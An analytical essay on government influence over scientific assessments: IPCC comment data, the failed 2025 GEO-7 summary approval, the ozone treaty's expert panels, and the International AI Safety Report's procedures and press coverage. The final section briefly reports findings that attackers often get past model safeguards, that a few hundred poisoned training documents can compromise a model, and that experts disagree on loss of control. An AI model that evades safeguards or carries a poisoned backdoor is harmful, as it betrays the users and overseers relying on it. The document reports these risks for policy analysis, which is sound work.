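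Wealthy countries sent most of the comments. The United States submitted 540 of those analysed, France 393, Britain 381 and Germany 241, compared with 202 from Saudi Arabia and 172 from India. The American and German success rates were both 37%, and Australia's was 43%. These countries also had many authors on the report, although Belgium and St Lucia did well with few or none.

Crippa and Bayer asked whether authors favour comments from the country they work in. Comparing national success rates would not answer this, because a rich country may have both more authors and more officials who can write a persuasive comment in English. Its comments could therefore do well even if no author cared where they came from.

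They therefore used the way the summary is built. Each passage cites the chapters of the full report that support it, and each chapter has a known team of authors. One figure on renewable energy, for instance, drew on two chapters with 24 authors between them, of whom three were academics at American universities. The home share for an American comment on that figure was therefore 12.5%. The statistical model was:

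accepted = β × home share + country effect + passage effect + error

The country effect accounts for anything that makes one government's comments more successful overall, such as a larger staff. The passage effect accounts for anything that makes a passage easier or harder to change, such as bad drafting. The coefficient β measures whether a government's comments succeed more often than usual on passages where more of the authors are from its country, after allowing for how other governments' comments fared on those passages.

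Each extra percentage point of academics from the commenting country on the writing team was associated with a 0.7-point rise in a comment's chance of success (β = 0.007, standard error 0.001). British academics made up 12% of the team that wrote one paragraph on energy demand, which by Crippa and Bayer's calculation raised the chances of a British comment by about 9 points. The predicted success rate is 63% when a third of the team are academics from the commenting country, and 43% when none are. Such a large share is unusual, so the British example is a better guide to the size of the effect.

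The result held when Crippa and Bayer left out any one country or passage, and when they controlled for the length and readability of comments. Governments did not aim their comments at passages where they had more authors. Purely editorial comments showed no home advantage, as expected if the advantage concerns content. The evidence on deletions is weaker. The model suggests that a large home share raises the chance of a deletion from 4% to 8%, but the estimate passes only a lenient statistical test, and in an alternative model it is indistinguishable from zero.

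### Careers, pressure or better comments

Crippa and Bayer attribute the home advantage to career incentives. Governments can reward loyal experts by appointing them to national commissions or nominating them for international jobs. They also set priorities for research funding, so an academic gains if the summary draws attention to a field that both the academic and the government want to promote. The funding explanation seems more plausible at the IPCC, where governments do not learn which author accepted a comment and so cannot easily reward loyalty.

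To check these assumptions, Crippa and Bayer surveyed authors from the last two assessments, and 225 of the 1,201 invited took part. Two-thirds said that IPCC reports affect national research strategies and funding. About a quarter said that future appointments, or the chance to shape funding, had motivated them to become authors. Almost half had felt a conflict between the report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one. Only 10% considered the summaries purely scientific documents. But some insisted that authors judge comments on their merits, and none of these answers shows that anyone accepted a weak comment to help their career.

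Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments directly pressure authors, because they found no clear home advantage among authors who work outside research, a group that includes ministry staff. That inference is shaky because the estimate for this group was 0.005 (standard error 0.003), not much below the 0.007 for academics. The data cannot rule out that ministry staff favour their governments as much as academics do. The group is also small and mixes officials with employees of companies and other international organisations.

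An experiment in the survey tested favouritism more directly. Each author saw six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the text. One comment asked to replace "dominant driver" with "primary driver" in a sentence about human influence on warming, and another asked to lower "high confidence" to "medium-to-high confidence". Half of the comments were labelled as coming from the author's own country and half from another country, chosen at random. Before running the experiment, Crippa and Bayer registered their prediction that authors would accept more comments from their own country.

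The 167 responding authors did not favor comments from their own governments. Across 966 decisions, they accepted about 54% of foreign comments and about 5 percentage points fewer domestic ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. Among academics, the gap was 3 points in the same direction. Among the 19 authors from outside research, it was roughly 20 points, a large gap but one based on very few people.

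Crippa and Bayer offer two reasons why the experiment differs from real reviews, and acknowledge that they thought of them afterwards. In a real review, an author can point to the full report to justify accepting a comment, but respondents had only one sentence. Real authors also decide in teams, while each respondent chose alone and may have wanted to look impartial. Ministry staff, who are most exposed to suspicion, may have overcorrected.

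Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment also fits a simpler explanation, that comments from home do well because they are better. A country with several experts on energy demand in its universities probably has officials who can get good advice on it. Its comments on energy demand would then be stronger than its comments on other subjects. The country effect would not remove this difference, because it only captures the average quality of a government's comments. In the experiment, the comments were the same whichever country's name they carried, and the home advantage disappeared. But the experiment was too small to settle the matter. Crippa and Bayer estimate that they would have needed about 400 respondents, so they could have missed a modest bias.

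Countries with few scientists lose out under either account, because they have neither sympathetic authors on the report nor specialists at home to improve their comments. Unlike good advice to officials, biased authors would also make the report less credible.

### Influence and improvement

Crippa and Bayer conclude from the number of accepted comments that political influence on the summary was "substantial". This conclusion assumes that the experts' draft is the scientific standard and that any change a government prompted is a departure from it. They state this assumption, but several of their own examples don't fit it well.

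The United States asked why the renewable energy figure showed solar panels supplying only 3% of electricity and onshore wind 6%, when the world had about 700 gigawatts of each. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar from the same capacity, which made the figure clearer for everybody. Yet the data counts this as a successful government intervention. It also adds to the evidence for a home advantage, because three of the 24 authors were American academics.

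Authors also rejected, at this stage, comments with a more obvious political purpose. Saudi Arabia called a sentence about warming under current policies "policy prescriptive" and asked for a rewrite. Argentina, a major beef exporter, wanted "low carbon options" in place of "plant-based diets". These comments come from a random sample of ten, which is too small to estimate how many accepted comments were improvements, but does show that accepting a comment doesn't necessarily distort the findings.

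The 31% could be too low as a measure of political influence, as well as too high, because a comparison that starts from the draft misses any influence on the draft itself. Authors write the draft knowing what governments are likely to attack, as Lahn found with the carbon budget, and some may leave a finding out for that reason. A better test would have independent experts, unaware of which government had commented, compare the old and new wording with the full report and judge which was more accurate.

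An earlier conference draft by the same two researchers, *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2024), examines which governments try hardest to change the text. It combines the written comments on the 2022 mitigation summary with records of the summary's approval session. Governments intervened more when their economies depended heavily on continued carbon emissions, because these countries expect to lose most from ambitious climate policy and a finding is easier to fight before it reaches the negotiations.

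That result fits Saudi Arabia's behaviour in the disputes over the IPCC, but a government can intervene without succeeding. Countries that don't have carbon-dependent economies also have a stake in the text. In Crippa and Bayer's later data, St Kitts and Nevis, Jamaica and St Lucia, which face severe damage from climate change, also sent many comments for their size.

The conference draft also measured how much the wording changed, by counting the character insertions and deletions needed to turn one version of a paragraph into another. On a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), the average paragraph scored 0.51 between the draft and the version that authors prepared for the session, and 0.39 between the draft and the approved text. As in the 2014 impacts summary, much of the rewriting happened before delegates met. The measure exaggerates changes in meaning, though, since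 moving a clause to the other end of a sentence lowers the score.

Bayer and Crippa also traced how one headline statement changed. The draft stressed that gains in energy efficiency had failed to offset growing carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry. Its authors toned this down after the written review, and governments softened it further in the session. This is closer to what critics mean by dilution than any count of words or comments, although one statement cannot show how common such changes were.

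### The summary that governments did not approve, 2025

In October 2025, governments reviewed the summary of the seventh Global Environment Outlook (GEO-7) and could not agree on any version of it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the Outlook roughly every five years, and it covers climate, biodiversity, land and pollution together. Governments have to approve its summary line by line and by consensus, as they do at the IPCC.

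Governments had asked for the report in March 2022. According to UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*, 287 experts from 82 countries contributed, and governments reviewed the summary in writing twice before they met. Delegates then had five days in Nairobi, from 27 to 31 October, to approve the summary. The timeline on UNEP's website lists this "Review and Approval Meeting" and the December launch but does not mention that the approval failed.

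The French news agency AFP, which saw the minutes, reported in *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025) that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. UNEP told AFP that governments had never before failed to agree a summary of the Outlook. As the talks closed, the European Union, Britain and several other countries criticised "diversion attempts" in a joint statement that named nobody.

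Robert Watson, one of the report's four co-chairs and a former chair of the IPCC, was blunter. He told BBC News, in an interview republished by Kapital FM, that a few countries had "basically just hijacked the process". He said the United States had stayed away until the very end, then joined by teleconference to say it could not agree with most of the report. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, also recalled that the Americans spoke only at the end, but she defended countries' right to disagree. The rule let a government block a text it had done little to negotiate.

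The agreed scope of GEO-7 was to assess "solutions pathways" and guide policymakers on practical steps, so the report could hardly avoid saying what should happen to fossil fuels. The objectors could argue that a call to phase them out is a policy recommendation and does not belong in a summary of evidence. That position is reasonable for a body like the IPCC, which aims to inform policy without prescribing it, but it is less convincing for a report meant to give practical guidance.

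The Outlook's broad scope also made agreement harder. The University of Bern's Centre for Development and Environment noted in its interview *We need stronger international cooperation, not less* that the Outlook covers the environment as a whole, unlike the IPCC's reports. Each added subject brings in more governments with interests to defend. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia gave way when it was about to be the only objector, but in Nairobi several governments objected to different parts of the text. Dropping the sentences on fossil fuels might have satisfied Saudi Arabia but not the countries that objected to the language on gender.

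UNEP published the report anyway. SDG Knowledge Hub reported that the full text, about 1,240 pages long, came out on 9 December with an executive summary and a set of key messages. No government had edited UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook 7 Executive Summary* line by line, and it carries the names of the co-chairs and authors. They could keep their conclusions on fossil fuels, but could not claim that governments had agreed to them.

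The difference soon mattered at the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, which met in Nairobi that December. Its members argued at length over whether to mention GEO-7 in one of the Assembly's decisions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) records that several delegations objected that governments had not approved the summary. Others wanted the reference because it would draw policymakers' attention to the report. Delegates eventually removed the reference. The Bulletin does not name the objectors, so they may not have been the countries that blocked the summary in October. But the episode shows how a government could withhold approval and then cite the lack of approval as a reason to ignore the report.

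Most governments did not turn against the science after the failure. On the first day of the preparatory talks, the European Union, Mexico and the group that represents scientists at the Assembly all regretted the missing summary, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). On the last day, Switzerland, speaking for 58 countries, regretted the challenges to the report and its summary and called for science free from political and financial interference. Ministers welcomed the launch of GEO-7 in their declaration. Iran kept its reservation about the report, and the United States disassociated itself from the declaration and everything else the Assembly had adopted.

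## The ozone panels: expert reports that governments do not edit

UNEP published GEO-7 without governments' approval only because the talks had failed. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, experts always publish without it. The treaty's member countries, known as parties, choose the questions. Panels of experts write and publish the answers, and the parties then negotiate a separate decision on what to do. Unlike at the IPCC, delegates never go through the experts' text line by line.

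Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, partly because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. In a 1987 treaty, governments agreed to freeze and then halve production and consumption of the main CFCs, with ten extra years for developing countries. They have since tightened the treaty repeatedly and added other chemicals. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

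### Three panels on a four-year cycle

Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties to assess its controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* (1999) credits Article 6 with separating assessment from political decisions. The parties endorsed four panels in Helsinki in 1989 and soon merged two of them. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* describes each remaining panel's role, and the Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) gives the panels' current make-up.

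| Panel | Subject | Experts in 2026 | From developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | The state of the ozone layer and related atmospheric science, including links with climate | 66 (at its review meeting) | 6 |
| Environmental effects | Effects of ozone loss on health and the environment | 32 | 6 |
| Technology and economics | Substitutes, alternative technologies, production and emissions | 19 | 9 |

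The technology panel also has five specialist committees, on refrigeration, foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, and medical and other chemicals. Members from developing countries hold 53 of the committees' 123 places. The technology panel is the only panel with formal terms of reference, which set a goal that about half the members come from developing countries. The science panel has no such goal. Most parties to the treaty are developing countries, but fewer than one in ten people at the science panel's review meeting came from them. Even if the panel's science is good, this low representation weakens its legitimacy.

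In the year after an assessment, the panels' co-chairs combine the three reports into a synthesis, and the parties set the questions for the next round. The panels also report new developments every year, and the technology panel regularly handles special requests. The Ozone Secretariat lists 23 entries for that panel in 2026, on subjects from propellants in asthma inhalers to fire suppression in aircraft.

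### Two texts instead of one

The scientific panel's co-chairs plan its report and choose the authors with help from a steering group of researchers. Outside scientists review the drafts. Authors and invited reviewers then meet for a week to agree on the conclusions of each chapter and the summary. The meeting resembles an IPCC approval session, except that the participants are scientists rather than government delegates.

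The technology panel's committees write their reports by consensus but must reflect minority views. They do not allow observers, and outsiders see drafts only by invitation. The panel then forwards each committee's report to the parties. It can attach comments, but it can change the text only to make editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. At a mid-year working-group meeting, delegates question the experts and start negotiating. The parties adopt decisions at their annual meeting.

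Because governments do not edit the ozone panels' reports, anyone can compare what the experts found with what governments did about it. At the IPCC, governments do much of their bargaining over the summary itself, and a reader needs the earlier drafts to see what changed.

Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, describes another unusual feature of the original treaty, which let a two-thirds majority of the parties tighten controls in response to new evidence if that majority accounted for half of world CFC consumption. Such adjustments to existing controls take effect without each country having to ratify them. The parties have relied on consensus anyway. During a dispute over committee membership in July 2026, the treaty's executive secretary said that a vote would be the first under the Protocol, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report,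 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

Governments can still influence a report by telling the panel what to calculate. The treaty has a fund that pays developing countries' compliance costs, and the technology panel estimates how much the fund needs. In May 2026 the panel estimated that it would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Donors including Canada, Japan and the European Union wanted estimates based on how much of the chemicals countries actually use, rather than on the official baselines the panel had used. The United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist". China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to match the needs the panel had identified. After a week of talks, the parties agreed on instructions for a supplementary report that would draw on past costs and on average funding over the previous six years.

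The donors had a financial interest in a lower figure, but they also had a reasonable argument, because the fund had not spent all the money from the previous round. In November the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over. They never changed the May estimate, so poorer countries can still cite it if the money runs short.

### Who writes the reports

Governments cannot edit the reports, so they care more about who writes them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* sets out the technology panel's current rules, which the parties adopted in 2012. Only a party can nominate someone to the panel itself. If the panel finds a suitable expert, that person's government has to agree. The Meeting of the Parties then appoints members for terms of up to four years. These rules gave governments more control over membership than they had before 2012. Under the Ozone Secretariat's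 earlier *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the panel could put forward its own nominees after consulting their governments.

Members serve in a personal capacity. They cannot be current representatives of a party, and they must not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. These rules stop a ministry from dictating a paragraph, but a member who wants a second term still needs the government's nomination. This creates a career incentive like those that Crippa and Bayer suspected at the IPCC.

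Members must disclose possible conflicts of interest and who pays for their participation every year, and report any important change within 30 days. They can withhold details for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but must then stay out of all discussions on related topics. Strong opinions do not count as a conflict, because the panel is supposed to balance people with different views and employers. If consultation fails to resolve a conflict, the panel can exclude a member from a particular piece of work by a three-quarters vote.

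These rules allow industry experts to serve, which makes sense when companies know most about how a refrigerant performs. They also still allow companies to host meetings. In 2025 two makers of cooling equipment, Danfoss in Denmark and Midea in China, each hosted a meeting of the refrigeration committee for free. This saves a small budget some money, but it is awkward because the 2012 decision calls it essential to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict between members' interests and their duties.

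### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Factories used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. The parties had agreed to end CFC production worldwide by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the amount in the air should have fallen steadily as the leaks declined.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. Scientists can work out global emissions of such a gas from a simple balance:

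emissions in a year = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the air

Sunlight destroys CFC-11 at a roughly known rate, so a slower fall in its concentration implies higher emissions. Montzka and colleagues estimated an increase in emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. They acknowledged that changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the increase. But the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the north. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

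That July, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published evidence that foam manufacturers in China were using the gas. In November 2018 the parties asked the science panel to review the measurements and the technology panel to identify possible sources. Their decision did not name China. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly to the area around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The technology panel's experts found that leaks from old foam were unlikely to explain the rise and that new production for foam was the most likely cause.

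The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal production sites. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter, between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008–2012 average.

The panels deserve only part of the credit for the fall in emissions. They did not discover the emissions, which were already falling before the technology panel finished its work. Publicity and Chinese enforcement better explain how quickly they fell. The panels gave the parties an official account of the evidence, which China could dispute but not block. Under the IPCC's rules, a single delegation could have held up a sentence on where the gas came from.

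A similar gap between reports and measurements has been harder to close for HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that escapes mainly from factories making a common refrigerant. Atmospheric measurements imply higher emissions than countries report. This was one of the more contentious subjects at the parties' meeting in November 2025, according to SDG Knowledge Hub. A year later, after an update from the science and technology panels, the parties encouraged countries to voluntarily share emission estimates based on measurements and asked the science panel for more analysis.

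To locate a source, scientists need monitoring stations in the right region, as they had for eastern China. Advisers to the parties have identified ten possible sites in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and South America. Saudi Arabia and India insisted in July 2026 that hosting a station must be voluntary and that the network must not be used for enforcement. In November the parties again failed to agree on the arrangements. The existing network depends heavily on American agencies. At a July 2025 meeting, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, warned of planned cuts at NASA and NOAA, and several parties cautioned against leaving the work to "just one country", IISD reported.

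### Recommendations and the methyl bromide exemptions

Under its terms of reference, the technology panel "does not recommend policy", but it can give technical recommendations when the parties specifically ask for them. The provision for technical recommendations was added only in 2012, after the parties had been asking for recommendations on exemptions for two decades. The panel may advise, for example, that a proposed use meets the parties' criteria for an exemption, but not that they should ban a chemical. This distinction between technical and policy advice works only if the criteria are technical, and the criteria for methyl bromide were partly economic.

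Farmers used the fumigant methyl bromide to sterilise soil, especially for strawberries and tomatoes. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40% of the world total. The parties agreed in 1997 that developed countries would phase it out by 2005, except for "critical" uses. A country seeking an exemption for CFCs had to show that the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, the applicant government decided whether losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption". The methyl bromide committee reviewed the applications and made recommendations.

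The committee had been divided from the start. Its 65 members in 1994 included producers who had no substitutes to sell. Gareau describes how manufacturers and many users fought for a finding that no alternatives existed, then attacked the report when the committee concluded that they did. In 1995 most members thought a 50% cut by 2001 was feasible. Of the rest, some thought all use could end by then, and others thought only a few per cent could. Recording such disagreements is honest, but it gave every side a passage to quote.

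By 1998 the committee had found alternatives for 95% of uses and no crop that needed the chemical. In 2003 it reported that alternatives were technically and economically viable for all strawberries and tomatoes. The American government replied with studies of particular growing areas and an analysis, partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission, by agricultural economists at the University of California, Davis. The economists predicted that some growers would lose market share to competitors elsewhere. Other economists found that a phase-out would benefit society overall.

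Both predictions could be true, because an efficient policy can still hurt a particular group of growers. American officials could also fairly point out that a worldwide review might miss local soil problems. But the exemption test favoured the growers because it was based on market disruption and not on overall welfare.

In Nairobi in November 2003 the other parties refused the American request. Claudia McMurray of the US delegation warned that this "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that made international progress possible. The parties later gave way and allowed the United States almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, about two-fifths of what it had used in 1991. By 2007 American exemptions had fallen to just over 5,000 tonnes. The European Union had the next largest exemptions that year, at 700 tonnes. By 2009 the United States held over 90% of the world's total exemptions.

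Gareau considers these exemptions evidence that the treaty had moved from protecting society to protecting the market position of individual users. He is a critic of the treaty's reliance on industry, but the two exemption tests support his view. Politics entered through the criteria and the parties' final vote of confidence in the American case. The committee's findings remained published, but the committee lost some credibility because both sides used its membership to discredit advice they disliked.

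It now has 14 members, half of them from developing countries. In July 2026 it reported that the world had phased out 62,000 tonnes of methyl bromide but that the amount in the air had stopped falling. The treaty exempts fumigation for quarantine and before shipping, and exporters and importers still use the chemical for both, even where safer alternatives work.

### Was ozone an easy case?

Gareau argues that the Protocol was close to a "best-case scenario" for the large CFC producers. A few companies, including DuPont in the United States and ICI in Britain, dominated the market and could afford to develop substitutes that smaller rivals could not. The first replacements, HCFCs, earned up to ten times as much as CFCs. The three smallest American producers had been sold by 1989. The earliest cuts were also cheap, since spray cans could use other propellants. On this view, the panels advised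 governments to do something that powerful companies were already prepared to accept.

The timing supports part of his argument. Governments signed the treaty in 1987 and set up the panels in 1989, so the panels cannot explain the original agreement. Negotiators in Montreal also agreed not to consider the newly discovered ozone hole over Antarctica. The panels could only have influenced what followed, as the parties turned a 50% cut into a near-total phase-out and extended it to other chemicals. Edward Parson, whose history Gareau draws on, considered the requirement for regular assessments the treaty's most important achievement.

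The companies' interests were less settled than the objection suggests. DuPont and ICI had stopped research on substitutes in 1981, partly because of the cost, and there were still no good replacements when the treaty was signed. The technology panel's committees, staffed largely by people from the industries concerned, then helped solve practical problems with the alternatives.

Halons, which are fire-fighting chemicals, are a better test because replacements were poor. The halon committee at first could not agree on more than a 60% cut. Yet developed countries ended production by the end of 1993, earlier than for CFCs, by avoiding unnecessary discharges and managing existing stocks better. These measures did not depend on any company having a profitable new chemical. Engineers with detailed knowledge were needed to see how much halon users were wasting.

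Methyl bromide was regulated under the same treaty as CFCs, with much the same panel procedure, but it was phased out more slowly. This is good evidence that expert independence is not enough when producers and users expect to lose money. The comparison is imperfect because methyl bromide had a looser exemption test and its producers sat on the committee from the beginning. Organisers excluded CFC producers from the first assessment in 1989, fearing they would obstruct it. But those companies did not obstruct the work when they joined later, which suggests that their commercial prospects mattered more than whether they were allowed on the panel.

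Chemistry also helped. CFC-11 has no significant natural source and stays in the air for decades, so a few stations can detect a global increase without any country's cooperation. Methyl bromide also comes from the oceans and burning vegetation, so human emissions are harder to isolate. Scientists also lowered their estimate of how much ozone methyl bromide destroys, from 0.7 to 0.4 times the figure for CFC-11. This left more room for argument but did not change the case for phasing it out.

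Most plausibly, producers' ability to profit from substitutes made the phase-out politically possible, and the panels made it faster and broader. Nobody can measure how much the panels contributed, because we can't observe how the 1990s would have gone if their reports had needed IPCC-style approval by governments.

### The 2026 assessments and the work cycle

The tenth round of assessments is almost complete. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the timetable for the science report. The final author meeting was in Geneva in July, the 55-page executive summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of December. Besides the usual trends in ozone and controlled chemicals, the report examines how spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would affect the ozone layer. Two of the panel's four co-chairs work for NOAA and NASA, the agencies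 whose budgets worried delegates in 2025.

On current plans, the treaty's trust fund would fall below its required reserve by 2031. In July 2026 the secretariat presented two alternatives to the current schedule of two meetings a year. One would move the mid-year working group online and lengthen the annual Meeting of the Parties. The other would hold the Meeting of the Parties every two years, with the working group meeting in the years between. Both would keep the four-year assessments, but under the second the panels could issue progress reports every four years instead of every year.

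Australia supported meeting every two years because decisions often take more than a year to show results. India and 14 other developing countries objected that online meetings would exclude some delegations and that fewer meetings could delay urgent decisions. Several of them blamed the funding shortage on countries that had not paid their contributions. The panels' own meetings and the travel of developing-country experts to them took only 4% to 6% of the trust fund's annual spending from 2022 to 2025, and more than 150 volunteers do most of the panels' work.

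A longer gap between progress reports would also be risky, because a problem like the CFC-11 emissions can emerge mid-cycle. The parties could still request a special report, as they did in 2018, but they would have fewer regular chances to learn that they needed one.

In Kigali in November, the parties chose modest changes. They will shorten the 2027 working-group meeting from five days to four as a trial, and the technology panel will present its progress report online. The methyl bromide and foams committees will normally report every two years, and some technical groups will meet in person less often. The synthesis of the 2026 assessments is due in time for the parties' 2027 meeting, where they expect to set the questions for 2030.

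## The International AI Safety Report: written for three summits

As host, Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to deliver the expert report that 30 countries backed at Bletchley Park. It also provided a secretariat from its own AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). As with the ozone panels, governments do not edit the text. But no treaty obliges them to reconsider anything in response to it, and the report goes to whichever summit comes next.

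### The chair has the final say

The rules, dated 1 February 2024, are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and has final approval of the text. The countries that attended Bletchley, and the United Nations, each nominate someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat look for consensus on disputed points, and the chair decides if there is none. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report must state where experts disagree and why, and it cannot recommend policies.

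A government therefore has much less leverage over this report than over an IPCC report. A lone objector on Bengio's panel can have the objection recorded in a footnote but cannot block a sentence.

The drawback is that trust in the report depends heavily on Bengio. He has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and readers who think such fears misplaced may distrust a report whose authors he picks. The list of contributors partly addresses this concern, since for the 2026 edition it includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists sceptical of predictions of imminent superintelligence, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Bengio and colleagues also state that the writers, under his leadership, jointly had "full discretion" over the content.

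A smaller difficulty is a possible conflict of interest. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, and the 2026 chapter on loss of control mentions this approach among several potentially promising lines of research. The passage is short, and Bengio's affiliation appears beside his name at the front. Still, the ozone treaty's technology panel can exclude a member from a piece of work over a conflict of interest, while the 2024 rules for the AI report provide only for transparency about contributors' interests.

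The UK government's claim that neither governments nor industry had any influence over the content of the first full edition is too strong if taken literally. It would be more accurate to say that governments could comment but could not insist on changes. Under the government's own rules, the secretariat collates the panel's comments, coordinates edits in response and advises the chair on making the report suitable for policymakers. For the 2026 edition, nine of the 14 secretariat staff worked for the UK institute and the other five for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio advises. Some panel members are officials. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes a deputy general counsel of the Commerce Department for the United States, along with professors from Brazil, China and India and a Sony executive for Japan.

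The UK government wrote these procedures for the first two publications only and intended to review them before any others. The web page that holds them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists one change since they appeared, a new list of panel members in July 2025. It shows no revision to the rules themselves, but practice has changed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now nominates a panel member too, and the report has updates between editions, which the rules don't mention.

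### Release dates and summits

Every edition has come out less than two weeks before a summit.

| Edition | Date planned in the 2024 rules | Release | Summit opened | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Second quarter of 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 4 |
| First full edition | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 10 February 2025 | 12 |
| Second edition | None | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 13 |

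The interim report came out on schedule, but the first full edition came out 29 days after its fourth-quarter deadline. If it had appeared on December 31, delegates to the Paris summit would have had 41 days to read it instead of 12.

These intervals are short for such a long document. The four days before the Seoul summit included a weekend. The 2026 edition has about 150 pages before its references, so a busy delegate probably read the three-page executive summary or the press release, if anything. Delegates who needed a translation could wait longer. The UK government added Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish versions of the first full edition's summary to its page on 18 February 2025, a week after the Paris summit ended. By comparison, governments approved the IPCC's report on 1.5°C two months before delegates argued over it at the Katowice conference.

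An earlier release would also have had a drawback, because the evidence would have been older by the time of the summit. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so even its newest sources were at least 11 weeks old when the New Delhi summit opened. That gap would hardly matter in climate science, but in AI it can be enough to make a number wrong, as the authors had learned the previous autumn.

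### Two updates and a narrower scope

In late 2025 Bengio's team published two short reports, called Key Updates, because the field was changing too quickly for one report a year. The first, on capabilities, came out on 15 October. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) said that leading systems could complete over 60% of a set of real software engineering problems, up from about 40% at the start of the year and none at the start of 2024. It added that the best score had passed 70% since the team finished the text. That note is unusually frank for a press release, and useful because it shows readers that the 60% figure is probably too low.

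The second update, on 25 November, covered safeguards. According to PR Newswire's summary, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), skilled attackers could still get past them about half the time with ten attempts. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could compromise a model. Models that anyone can download were less than a year behind the leading models. The number of companies with a framework for managing serious risks had more than doubled during 2025, but it remained uncertain whether the frameworks worked.

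Neither update was tied to a summit. They gave officials preparing for the New Delhi summit current material to read in October and November, when they had more time to use it than in the two weeks before the opening. An institute with urgent results could also publish an update between summits with little effort.

The second edition also covers less than the first. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. After what Bengio called extensive consultation, the 2026 edition concentrated on "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. He explained that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel, could cover the wider effects. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

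Both reasons are sensible, but the change moved the report closer to the concerns of the Bletchley Park summit just as later summits were moving away from them. India had built its summit around the spread and benefits of AI, and Bengio's team dropped several topics that many governments there would have recognised as their own concerns. The team did keep chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which are hardly frontier issues in the way bioweapons are.

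### From chapter to press release

Delegates don't negotiate the summary, so any change of wording between the full text and the press release comes from the chair's side. Three findings from the 2026 edition show how much these changes can vary. The press release is *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026).

| Finding | Chapter | Summary pages | Press release |
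|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and software tasks | 50% success on tasks that take a person just over two hours; 80% only on 25-minute tasks | Agents reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour | Agents can complete some tasks of "multiple hours" |
| Help with biological weapons | Studies suggest much more help than the internet alone gives, but larger studies are needed | Developers added safeguards because they could not exclude that models would help novices | Almost the same as the summary |
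| Loss of control over AI | Experts disagree, from "implausible" to possible human extinction | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas | No mention |

The finding about software comes from tests in which researchers measure a task's length by how long a human programmer needs, then record how often an AI agent completes it. The success rate varies with task length, so the length of task an AI can do depends on the success rate required. At the end of 2025, it was a little over two hours at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. The summary rounds the 80% figure up to "half an hour" and uses "reliably" to mark the higher standard. The "multiple hours" in the press release can only be the 50% figure, but the release omits that the agent failed half the time on tasks of that length.

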